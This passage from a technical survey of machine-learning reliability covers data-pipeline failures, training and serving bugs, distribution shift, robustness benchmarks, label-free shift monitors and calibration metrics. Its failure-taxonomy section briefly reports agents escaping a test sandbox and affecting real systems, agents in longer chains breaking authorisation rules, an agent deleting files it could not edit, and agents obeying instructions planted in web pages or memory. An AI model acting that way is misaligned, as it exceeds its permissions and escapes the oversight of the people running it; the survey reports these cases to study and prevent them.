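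Problems with outside data providers drew more "frequent" ratings than any other issue. A provider may go offline or change how programs must request its data, leaving the system without data. It may also change the format or content of the data it sends. One provider switched its dates from the British format to the one used by Unix computers. A weather service corrected old readings from a broken sensor without telling its customers, so a model had been trained on readings that no longer matched the service's records. One interviewee pointed out that people running AI systems care if a service sometimes breaks, though most of a provider's customers don't.

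Data that change in meaning can do more harm than data that stop arriving, because the model keeps producing predictions. If a weather feed switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a mild day of 20 degrees arrives as 68. A model that uses the feed to forecast electricity demand will then forecast for a heatwave hotter than any on record, and the software will not crash.

A data pipeline is the chain of programs that collects raw data, cleans them and converts them into the numbers a model expects. It is brittle if it can't handle something its writers didn't foresee, such as a missing value or text in place of a number. Some pipelines then crash, while others pass meaningless values to the model. Programs that copy data from web pages are especially brittle, because a slight change to the page can break them. At one company a scheduled script failed and nobody noticed for several days, so the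 model trained only on old data.

Interviewees offered several remedies for bad data sources but none for brittle pipelines. Some fetched the same information from two providers and compared the values. One team returned to an earlier version of its model when the latest training data were poor, and another practitioner warned users when a prediction was likely to be worse than usual. Automatic alerts help too, but one interviewee feared that clients who received too many would shut the system down.

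### Why tests before release mislead

Developers usually test a model offline, meaning on stored data before anyone uses the model. Several interviewees had released models that disappointed them in use. Côté and colleagues hold that offline results are inaccurate even when the test data match the data in use, though an unrepresentative test set would also explain the disappointing performance.

Improving a model may not improve the product or the business, for two reasons. First, developers improve a measure such as accuracy, while the business has a different goal. A shop's recommendation engine can become more accurate and earn no more money if the products it recommends bring little profit. Second, the model is only one part of a system. One interviewee said that a better component for interpreting search queries may not improve a search engine's results, because other components also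 affect them.

The model's error rate may still match the test result, but the test can't measure how often the service fails, because that depends on how the rest of the system handles each error.

However, some of the interviewees' cases do seem to involve unrepresentative tests. One practitioner simulated the setting in which her model would run but overlooked that data would arrive late, so the model in use had to predict further ahead than it had in the simulation. Two others described tests that gave a model information it wouldn't have had in real use. A more careful offline test could have caught these problems.

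Interviewees tested in real use instead where they could. In an A/B test, developers randomly assign users to the old or the new version and compare the results. One practitioner who had worked hard on a simulation concluded that she should have moved to A/B testing sooner, because it was easier and more accurate. But A/B testing exposes real users to any failures, so it is more suitable for a shop's system than for a car's. Even in real use, developers need a measure of success. A practitioner who worked on recommendations tracked how often customers returned their purchases, but conceded that it was "just a belief" that fewer returns meant happier customers.

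### Failures while training a model

The best-known counts of quality issues in deep learning come from model training. *An Empirical Study on Quality Issues of Deep Learning Platform*, by Gao, Shi and colleagues, examined 360 problems that Microsoft's developers and researchers reported between November 2021 and February 2022 with Platform-X, the company's internal service for training and testing models. In most cases a training job crashed (55%), would not start, hung or ran too slowly, and none of the problems was a wrong prediction by a model.

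| Source of the fault | Issues | Share | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 102 | 28.33% | Outage of a single machine (50) |
| Platform | 102 | 28.33% | Defect in the platform's software or settings (37) |
| User | 156 | 43.34% | Bug in the user's code (54) |

Support staff dealt with 34.72% of the issues by resubmitting the job unchanged. This works because most hardware and platform faults affect only one or a few machines. Once the platform has removed a faulty machine, a new run will probably use healthy ones.

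Large jobs are more exposed to such faults because they depend on every chip. Gao and colleagues describe a job on 56 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in deep learning) that failed because of a memory error in one of them. If each processor had a 0.1% chance of failing during a run, independently of the others, a job on 56 processors would have a 5.4% chance of failing (1 − 0.999^56), and a job on 1,000 would have a 63% chance.

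The 43.34% for users includes cases where the platform arguably worked as intended. Platform-X automatically stops jobs that leave their processors idle for too long. Some users didn't know this rule, left interactive programs waiting for input, and reported a problem when the platform stopped those programs. Microsoft may regard this as correct service, but users who lose work probably see it as a failure.

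These percentages are shares of reported problems, so they don't show how likely a job is to fail. They also leave out failures that nobody noticed. A job that finishes but produces a slightly worse model may go unreported, unlike a crash.

Large models need more memory than one chip has, so developers use software frameworks to split training across many chips. In *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025) classified 849 problems that users had posted about the frameworks DeepSpeed (496), Colossal-AI (305) and Megatron-LM (48). Half of the problems (49.8%) arose during training and evaluation, a quarter (24.7%) while users were installing or loading the software, and 9.3% while they were setting up communication between chips, for example because a firewall blocked the traffic. About 95% of these communication problems occur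 only when training is split across chips.

Some of the problems damage the model instead of stopping the job. In one DeepSpeed case, the framework kept using low-precision numbers when it should have switched to more precise ones, which made training unstable and left the model poorly trained. About 10% of the 849 problems concerned inference, which means using a trained model to produce answers. In 11.6% of these, or about ten cases, the model's output was inconsistent, often because the framework had split the model across chips whose calculations diverged. These cases are few, but users may not notice inconsistent output, while they would notice a failed installation.

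Managing software versions solved 37% of the problems, and adjusting the framework's distributed features and communication settings solved another 32%. These figures may make the bugs look easier to fix than they are, because Ma and colleagues left out problems that required changing the framework's own code.

### Failures without an error message

Changes to a finished model can cause errors that nobody notices. Developers often compress a network so that it runs faster or fits on a phone. One method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits, and this rounding slightly changes the scores the network computes. If a road-sign classifier gave "stop" a score of 2.31 and "speed limit" 2.29, rounding might turn these into 2.28 and 2.30, changing the answer from "stop" to "speed limit".

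Accuracy can hide such changes. Suppose the original classifier gets 9,900 of 10,000 test photographs right. The compressed version gets 60 of those wrong but gets 60 others right that the original got wrong, so accuracy is 99% both times. If the 60 new errors are all on temporary signs at roadworks, the system has become much worse there, and a team that compares only accuracy will release it. Comparing the two versions' answers on each photograph would reveal the changes. The team can do this without ground truth labels, but would need them to decide which version is right.

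Hardware can also produce wrong numbers without warning. Many chips check their memory for errors, and the job on 56 processors failed because one of them reported an error it could not correct. A silent error escapes every check, so the program continues with the wrong number. Computers store numbers as bits, each 0 or 1. In one 16-bit format common in deep learning, changing a single bit of 0.5 can turn it into 0.504, 1 or about 1.7 × 10^38, depending on which bit changes. The smallest change will seldom matter, and the largest will probably produce obvious nonsense. A moderate change is harder to detect because its result may look like any other wrong answer.

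Other silent failures come from serving, which means running a finished model and delivering its answers to users. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described such failures in unusual detail. Users of the company's Claude models began complaining of worse answers in early August, and engineers eventually found three separate bugs.

One bug sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts, and these servers gave worse answers. Another, a configuration error, occasionally gave a high probability to text fragments that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. A third was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. When Claude writes, the software first picks out the most probable next fragments, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. With certain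 model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, the compiler bug made this method return completely wrong fragments. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug's behaviour also changed when they switched on their debugging tools.

The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. After a routine change on August 29 the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small error rate can affect many users because each user sends many messages. If messages are misrouted independently at a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 of them has a 30% chance (1 − 0.992^45) of at least one being misrouted. The actual errors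 were clustered, because a user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had none.

Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If a model's true success rate drops from 80% to 77% and developers test each version on 500 tasks, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the two scores by about 2.6 percentage points. That makes a real three-point drop hard to distinguish from noise.

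In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. One of them, made on March 4, reduced the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code did before answering, because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users disliked the trade-off, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. Whether the change was a failure depends on how much speed counts as part of the service.

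The other two changes did harm that Anthropic had not foreseen. From March 26, the program was supposed to delete the agent's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug made it do so again at every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found it forgetful and repetitive. Reviews by people and by software had missed the bug, as had several kinds of automated test. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of the agent's messages. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction.

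OpenAI's investigation of complaints about its programming agent, Codex, was less conclusive. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported that the team had found no single large cause. One bug made the agent switch languages in the middle of an answer, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also removed some older hardware that gave slightly worse results. Tibo doesn't explain why the results were worse, so this is not a confirmed case of silent hardware errors. The team missed at least one fault. In January 2026 Fitch, a software developer, reported that Codex had been running some commands with different settings from the user's own since October, with no obvious error message.

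In all three investigations, users complained before the companies' own tests showed a problem. But complaints are a poor substitute for measurement, because a language model's answers vary even when nothing has broken. Anthropic at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels by where in the system they arise, because a wrong number in a chip needs a different remedy from an agent that exceeds its authority.

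| Level | What fails | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, its data, or the software and hardware that run it | An invented citation, a slow answer, a changed date format, a misrouted request |
| 2. Operational loop | An agent's cycle of observing, planning, acting and checking | An agent that relies on outdated memory or retries a task without limit |
| 3. Agentic conduct | The agent's compliance with rules on permission, honesty, privacy and safety | An agent that forwards private emails because a web page told it to |
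| 4. Network and governance | The way agents work together, or people's oversight of them | Several agents built on one model that all make the same mistake |

Pan and colleagues put the Deloitte report and Air Canada's chatbot mainly at Level 1. Most of the failures that practitioners and Microsoft's users reported also belong there, as do errors from compression and faulty chips. But the Deloitte report also reached a government client before anyone had checked its references, which looks like a Level 4 failure of oversight. Unequal error rates can involve both levels, because the model makes the wrong predictions and people decide not to compare groups.

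Levels 2 and 3 differ in that an agent can complete every check in its loop and still do something it had no permission to do, because no check covered that action. When Codex couldn't edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote a new one, so an interruption between the two steps could leave the user with neither. This case is borderline because it is a flaw in the loop, but Pan and colleagues also count actions that violate reversibility requirements as Level 3 failures. The Claude Code bug is also hard to place, because its cause was an ordinary software defect (Level 1) and its effect was an agent working from incomplete memory (Level 2).

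Pan and colleagues accept that a serious incident may span several levels. In recent cybersecurity tests, agents found a way out of the closed environment meant to contain them, kept going, and affected real systems. Pan and colleagues classify each part separately: the discovery of the exit (Level 1), the failure to stop (Level 2), the unauthorised effects (Level 3) and the weak supervision of the test (Level 4).

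Level 4 failures can occur even when the agents seem to be doing well. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents passed tasks down a chain of command. In some cases, agents in longer chains completed more of the work but also broke authorisation rules more often. Counting only finished tasks would have made the longer chains look more reliable.

Quality issues and attacks can occur at the same level. An agent that acts on an outdated note in its memory and one that acts on a note planted by an attacker both fail at Level 2, but only the second failure involves an adversary. The levels are more useful for choosing a remedy. Checking sources may prevent an invented citation, but it won't stop an agent with permission to delete a database from deleting it. For such agents, Pan and colleagues recommend describing the work as carefully as for a junior employee while restricting access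 as for an untrusted account, with permission checks that the agent cannot waive.

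## Errors when inputs differ from the training data

A deployed model often receives data that differ from its training data. Researchers call this a distribution shift. The drift that practitioners complained about is a distribution shift that develops over time.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let *x* be an input and *y* its correct label. The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of meeting each pair, and we can write it in two ways:

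P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) P(*x* | *y*)

Here P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of label *y* for input *x*, and P(*x* | *y*) is the probability of input *x* among cases with label *y*. Each type of shift changes a different factor in this product.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(*x*) | P(*y* \| *x*) | Cars move to a rainier town. More photographs show wet signs, but a wet stop sign is still a stop sign. |
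| Label shift | P(*y*) | P(*x* \| *y*) | In winter more of a clinic's patients have flu, with the same symptoms as flu patients in summer. |
| Concept drift | P(*y* \| *x*) | Possibly P(*x*) | People who typed "corona" into a search engine in 2018 often wanted the beer. In 2020 most wanted the virus. |

Label shift can lower accuracy even if the model handles each kind of case as well as before. Suppose a program recognises 70% of flu patients and correctly clears 95% of the others. In summer, when 2% of patients have flu, its accuracy is 0.02 × 70% + 0.98 × 95%, or 94.5%. In winter, when 30% have flu, accuracy drops to 87.5%.

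The types of shift are hard to tell apart from inputs alone. A flu epidemic brings in more patients with fever, so P(*x*) changes too, and someone who saw only the symptoms could mistake label shift for covariate shift. Concept drift may not change the inputs at all.

### Harmful and benign shift

A shift is harmful if the model's accuracy falls on the new data and benign if it doesn't. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, measured this for 14 datasets with a known shift. After the shift, accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points on a dataset for predicting people's incomes and fell by 83.5 points on one for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land.

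A shift counted as harmful only if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points, a margin that allows for chance differences between samples, so the 4.5-point drop on a dataset of celebrity photographs counted as benign. But the same drop in a road-sign reader, from 99% to 94.5% accuracy, would produce more than five times as many errors, so its operator would need a much stricter limit.

### Corruption benchmarks

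The easiest way to test a model on shifted inputs is to damage ordinary test photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy image compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs. Each kind has five levels of severity, which gives 75 versions of the test. Developers are not supposed to train models on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model classifies images with kinds of damage that were not in its training data.

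Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a model's errors by those of a baseline, the 2012 network AlexNet. For corruption *c*, with E(*s*, *c*) as the error rate at severity *s*, the corruption error is

CE(*c*) = [E(1, *c*) + … + E(5, *c*)] / [E_AlexNet(1, *c*) + … + E_AlexNet(5, *c*)]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of a network's scores on all 15 corruptions, usually given as a percentage. ResNet-50, a later and deeper network than AlexNet, scored 66% for fog and 57% for brightness, which means its error rates were 66% and 57% of AlexNet's. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error rates as 82% for fog and 56% for brightness. ResNet-50 was therefore wrong on about 54% of foggy photographs (0.66 × 82%) and 32% of those with altered brightness.

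ResNet-50's mCE was 76.7%, against 100% for AlexNet by definition. The lower score does not by itself show greater robustness, because ResNet-50 also had a lower error rate on undamaged photographs (23.9%, against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version of the score, which subtracts the error on undamaged photographs first. By this measure ResNet-50 was no more robust than AlexNet. The published figures imply that corruption raised ResNet-50's average error by about 37 points, to 61%, and AlexNet's by about 35 points, to 79%.

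An mCE also does not estimate how often a system will fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world, but the mCE weights all 15 equally. For a camera inside a warehouse, snow and frost still make up two fifteenths of the score.

### Recent tests of vision-language models

Recent benchmarks apply the same method to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models on pictures with 133 kinds and degrees of damage. The table covers six of the nine models in the paper's main comparison, on a set of 869 questions that mostly require looking at the picture. The average drops and the last column are calculated from the paper's published figures. The baseline for the mCE is Gemma-3-12B, the least accurate model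 on undamaged pictures.

| Model | Accuracy on undamaged pictures | Average drop (points) | Largest drop (points) | mCE | Error on undamaged pictures relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 1.7 | 29.4 | 63% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 2.5 | 30.2 | 71% | 67% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 2.1 | 33.9 | 78% | 79% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 2.7 | 29.4 | 92% | 91% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 3.5 | 30.5 | 98% | 93% |
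| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 2.8 | 32.1 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns are nearly the same, so the mCE here adds little to accuracy on undamaged pictures. It also hides the worst cases, since most kinds of damage barely mattered but every model lost at least 26 points under some condition. The most damaging changes were resampling, which alters a picture's resolution, and elastic distortion, which stretches small regions of it. Resampling is a particular concern because ordinary software does it whenever it resizes a picture, so a careless step in a data pipeline could cause such a failure.

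How bad a picture looked to a person poorly predicted how much accuracy fell. Mild glass blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Mild glass blur even did more harm than severe glass blur, so a team that tests only the highest severity could miss a serious weakness. Saxena and colleagues suspect that glass blur does more harm than darkening because these models cut a picture into small patches, which local distortion scrambles and darkening leaves intact, but they didn't test this explanation.

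Some of the measured drops may come from correct answers that were marked wrong. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points and inverting their colours lowered them by 10.1, but the benchmark kept the original answers. If a question asks which object is at the top or what colour a car is, the change to the picture can make a different answer correct.

Corruption can also seem to improve accuracy. On a second set of harder, exam-style questions, one small model did slightly better with damaged pictures than with undamaged ones. Seeing the picture raised accuracy on this set by only 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on the first set, and a test that models can largely pass without the pictures is a poor measure of how well they see. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models and likewise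 found that mild corruption could raise accuracy, partly through unstable changes from wrong answers to right ones. They chose questions on which corruption affected the models' predictions, so their results can't show how common this is in use.

*VLM-RobustBench* covers only models with downloadable weights and 4 to 30 billion parameters. Larger commercial models may do better, but higher accuracy does not guarantee greater robustness. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test with 14 kinds of corruption in which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated.

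Corrupted inputs can also weaken a safeguard elsewhere in the system. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, studied a cascade, in which a small network answers when its confidence is high and passes other pictures to a large one. The cascade was 92.2% accurate on small photographs in ten categories, but only 80% to 85% accurate on sequences of gradually changing pictures. The small network should have passed on more of these pictures, but the share it passed on fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%. The cascade's answers also changed less often from one frame to the next, so an operator who monitored only their stability would have thought the system had improved.

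### Natural-shift tests

A natural-shift test uses unaltered inputs from another place, time or round of collection. Some of these tests are re-collected versions of existing test sets, such as ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1. The latter imitates the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with only subtle differences. Other tests use differences between institutions, such as Camelyon17, which contains microscope slides of lymph nodes from several hospitals that stain and photograph their slides differently. In the 2026 survey of 14 datasets, accuracy fell by 12.4 points on CIFAR-10.1 and by 8.9 points on Camelyon17.

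When testers corrupt a photograph artificially, they can choose how severe the damage is and compare results on the same photograph before and after, so any new error must come from the damage. With new photographs, many things change at once. If accuracy falls on slides from another hospital, the cause may be the stain, the scanner or the patients. A re-collected test set may also be harder, for example because the people who assembled it accepted more ambiguous pictures.

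Natural tests include differences that nobody thought to simulate. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial damage can be a poor predictor of robustness to new photographs. But each natural test is only one example of what might change, so a model that does well on slides from a second hospital may still fail on slides from a third.

### Relying on the background

A background can be a spurious feature, like the water behind most water birds in a set of bird photographs. One animal classifier labelled any animal pictured against a bright background "wolf".

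Tian, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?*, developed a test based on metamorphic testing, a way of checking software when the right outputs are unknown. A tester may not know the sine of some number *x*, but does know that sin(π + *x*) must equal −sin(*x*), and a program that breaks this rule has a fault. Tian and colleagues wrote two such rules for pictures:

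1. If someone corrupts the object and leaves the background alone, the model should change its answer or become less certain of it.
2. If someone corrupts the background and leaves the object alone, the answer should stay the same.

Suppose a model labels a photograph of a computer mouse on a desk "mouse". If removing the mouse from the image does not lower the model's confidence in that label, the model was probably using the desk. If removing only the desk changes the label, that also suggests the model needed the desk.

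The researchers checked the test by examining by hand the answers it flagged for three ImageNet models. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that were unreliable, was 64.1% for the first rule and 96.4% for the second. The main cause of false alarms was poor marking of object locations in the dataset. Precision doesn't measure how many unreliable answers the test missed.

Tian and colleagues then ran the test on 18 ready-made ImageNet models and found that each gave thousands of correct answers that broke one of the rules. An early version of the study, *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (2019), found that over 5.3% of correct answers from ten models broke a rule, where an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five. The problem was more common in pictures with small objects, and it was not necessarily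 less common in more accurate models.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Applications*, Tian (2023) holds that a reliable classifier must rely on the object, much as Pan and colleagues count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure. The test is better seen as a warning about covariate shift, because a model that relies on the background may fail when the computer mouse is on a kitchen floor. Even that warning is imperfect, since a picture with a blanked-out background is itself unlike anything in the training data, and a model may fail on it for that reason alone. People also use context, and might recognise a small blurred mouse only because it lies next to a keyboard.

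### Detecting harmful shift without labels

These tests take place before release or need labelled data. Once a system is in use, it receives plenty of inputs, but the correct answers often arrive late or never. A hospital model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days can't be checked for two weeks.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a monitor called D3M that needs only the inputs. It relies on the fact that many different classifiers could fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree on inputs similar to the training data, which leave little room for disagreement, but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. More disagreement is therefore a sign that the model may be guessing. D3M works in four steps:

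1. **Train.** Developers train a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single set. The average over this range determines the model's official answer.
2. **Measure disagreement.** For a batch of *m* inputs, the program draws *K* alternative sets of answers from the plausible scores. For each set it computes the share of answers that differ from the official ones. The statistic φ is the largest of these *K* shares.
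3. **Calibrate.** The program computes φ for many batches of held-out data from the same source as the training data. This shows how large φ gets when nothing has changed.
4. **Monitor.** The program computes φ for each new batch and raises an alarm if it is at least as high as the 1 − α quantile of the calibration values, where α is the false-alarm rate that the operator will accept.

For example, suppose an operator uses batches of 50 and sets α to 10%. In 90% of the calibration batches, φ was below 16%. For a new batch, the program draws three alternative sets, which differ from the official answers on 5, 9 and 7 inputs. Then φ is 9/50, or 18%, which is above 16%, so the program raises an alarm.

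D3M doesn't need the training data after release, which helps hospitals that may not keep patients' records on every device. But varying only the last layer produces alternatives that mostly agree with each other. To get more variety, D3M draws each answer at random according to its probability instead of always taking the most likely one. This makes the statistic noisier and its settings harder to choose.

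The mathematical guarantee covers an idealised version of D3M that searches through all classifiers with a low enough error on the training data. It also assumes two classes and pure covariate shift. If the shift is benign, the chance of a false alarm is at most

α + (1 − α) · O(exp(−*n*ε₀² + *d*))

where *n* is the number of training examples, *d* measures how flexible the type of model is, and ε₀ is a safety margin between measured and true error. O(…) means "up to a constant factor". The extra term becomes small only when *n* is well above *d*/ε₀², which is 100*d* for a margin of 0.1. Since *d* grows with the number of weights, a network with millions of weights might need hundreds of millions of examples. For large networks the guarantee therefore says little, and the case for D3M depends on experiments.

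In three of these, accuracy was known to fall and α was 10%. The table compares how often D3M and Detectron raised an alarm. Detectron is an earlier method that needs the training data and extra training for each check.

| Test | What changed | D3M, batches of 10 | D3M, batches of 50 | Detectron, batches of 10 | Detectron, batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Re-collected photographs | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
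| Camelyon17 | Hospital that supplied the slides | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| UCI Heart Disease | Hospital that treated the patients | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |

D3M did about as well as Detectron on the first two tests. Its heart disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50. On CIFAR-10.1, five other monitors raised an alarm for only 4% to 12% of batches of 50, roughly the rate expected from false alarms, although the model did worse on these new photographs.

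Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included other ages, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change. Even when the monitor works as intended, an operator who sets α at 10% and checks one batch a week should expect about five false alarms a year.

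### A monitor for tabular foundation models

D3M requires a network with a special last layer, trained for one task. It doesn't suit tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL, which aren't trained on the task they are used for. Instead, the user supplies a table of labelled examples along with the new cases, and the model predicts the labels of the new cases.

For these models, *When to Trust a PFN* introduces a monitor called CALD. It keeps a small set of labelled examples, the anchor, and briefly retrains the last part of the model to label the anchor correctly while contradicting the model's original answers on a new batch of inputs. If the new batch resembles the familiar data, these aims conflict and the loss on the anchor stays high. If the batch is very different, the model can do both and the loss drops. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the anchor loss is unusually low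 compared with the losses for *K* calibration batches.

Its false-alarm guarantee is simpler than D3M's. If nothing has changed, the chance of an alarm is at most α + 1/(*K* + 1), whatever the size of the network. With α at 5% and 50 calibration batches, the limit is 7%. The guarantee holds only if the operator fixes all settings in advance. In the main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues chose one setting using data they knew had shifted, so the guarantee doesn't cover those results. They report that a fixed setting worked about as well on average. The guarantee also doesn't limit alarms on benign shifts, where the inputs have changed but accuracy has not fallen.

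The table averages their published results over the seven harmful and seven benign datasets, with batches of 128.

| Monitor | Alarm on harmful shift | No alarm on benign shift |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Confidence in the top answer | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, based on the model's gradients | 76% | 64% |
| Distance to the nearest known examples | 86% | 14% |

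CALD with TabICL has the best combination of the two rates, but simply monitoring the model's confidence detected as many harmful shifts and raised only somewhat more false alarms on benign ones. These rates are averages, and on data about bank marketing, CALD raised a false alarm for at least 98% of batches with either model. These figures don't show whether CALD is better than D3M, because the two studies used different models and batch sizes, and the CALD study did not compare the two methods.

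### What the monitors miss

D3M fails when the plausible classifiers make the same mistakes. If their largest disagreement is no greater on the new data than on the old, the theory shows that D3M detects a harmful shift barely more often than it raises false alarms, no matter how large the batch is. This failure is less likely when the model is more accurate.

CALD has trouble distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones because it responds to changes anywhere in the inputs, while accuracy depends only on how many inputs fall where the model makes mistakes. Suppose a bank's model makes all its errors on self-employed applicants, who are 5% of the total, and gets 40% of them wrong, for an overall error rate of 2%. If their share doubles, the error rate doubles to 4%, but 95% of the inputs may look much as before. If the other applicants become much younger instead, the error rate stays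 at 2%, although the inputs have changed far more. CALD might miss the first change and raise an alarm for the second. Its designers also exclude pure label shift, attacks, inputs that belong to none of the known categories, and engineering errors. CALD may still raise an alarm in such cases, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

Monitoring confidence and disagreement cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. If people type "corona" as often as before but now want news of a virus, a search engine's model will return results about beer with the same confidence and the same level of disagreement. The search engine's operator can discover the error only from new evidence about the right answer, such as which results people click.

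## When a system's confidence is wrong

A wrong answer does more harm when a model gives it with high confidence, because most safeguards respond only to low confidence. Suppose a car's sign-recognition model mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. If its confidence is 0.55, the car can slow down, consult its map or take another photograph. A confidence of 0.99 triggers none of these safeguards, so the car drives through the junction.

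A classifier's confidence usually comes from the softmax function, which turns the scores from the network's final layer into positive numbers that add up to 1. For category *j* with score z_j, out of *J* categories,

p_j = exp(z_j) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_J)]

The softmax formula turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the system's confidence is the largest of these, 0.67. The formula doesn't ensure that answers with a confidence of 0.67 are right 67% of the time, even though the numbers look like probabilities.

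### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. It has good discrimination if correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

A model can be well calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Another classifier might give 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.98 to every wrong one. A threshold of 0.985 would separate them perfectly, but anyone who took 0.98 at face value would trust answers that are always wrong.

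### Measuring both

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort *n* answers into *B* bins by confidence, compare the accuracy in each bin with the mean confidence there, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers n_b:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / *n*) · |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, which are sorted into two bins by confidence. The first bin has 60 answers with a mean confidence of 0.95, and 85% of them are correct. The second has 40 answers with a mean confidence of 0.60, and 55% of them are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

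The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence c_i and its outcome z_i, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σ_i (c_i − z_i)²

If all 60 confident answers have a confidence of 0.95 and the other 40 have 0.60, the Brier score is 0.1825, and lower is better. Changing the two values to 0.85 and 0.55, which match the true accuracy, lowers the score to 0.1755. Giving all 100 answers a confidence of 0.73, the overall accuracy, raises it to 0.197, because the confidences are still perfectly calibrated but no longer separate the better answers from the worse ones. The Brier score therefore reflects both calibration and discrimination. It also depends heavily on accuracy, so scores are hard to compare between easy and difficult tasks.

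The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures discrimination alone. The curve shows, for every possible threshold, the share of correct answers above the threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = [pairs with the correct answer higher + ½ · tied pairs] / all pairs

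The example has 73 correct and 27 wrong answers, which make 1,971 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has higher confidence in 51 × 18 = 918 pairs, and 855 pairs are tied. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.68. A useless score would get 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Changing the confidences from 0.95 to 0.85 and from 0.60 to 0.55 reduces the ECE to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.68, because the order of the answers stays the same.

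Temperature scaling is a common correction for poor calibration. Developers divide all of a network's scores by one number, the temperature, which they choose using labelled data. With a temperature of 2, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and confidence in the top category drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The top category never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested temperature scaling with four image networks on four datasets, and the average AUROC was 0.876 with or without it.

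### What binning hides

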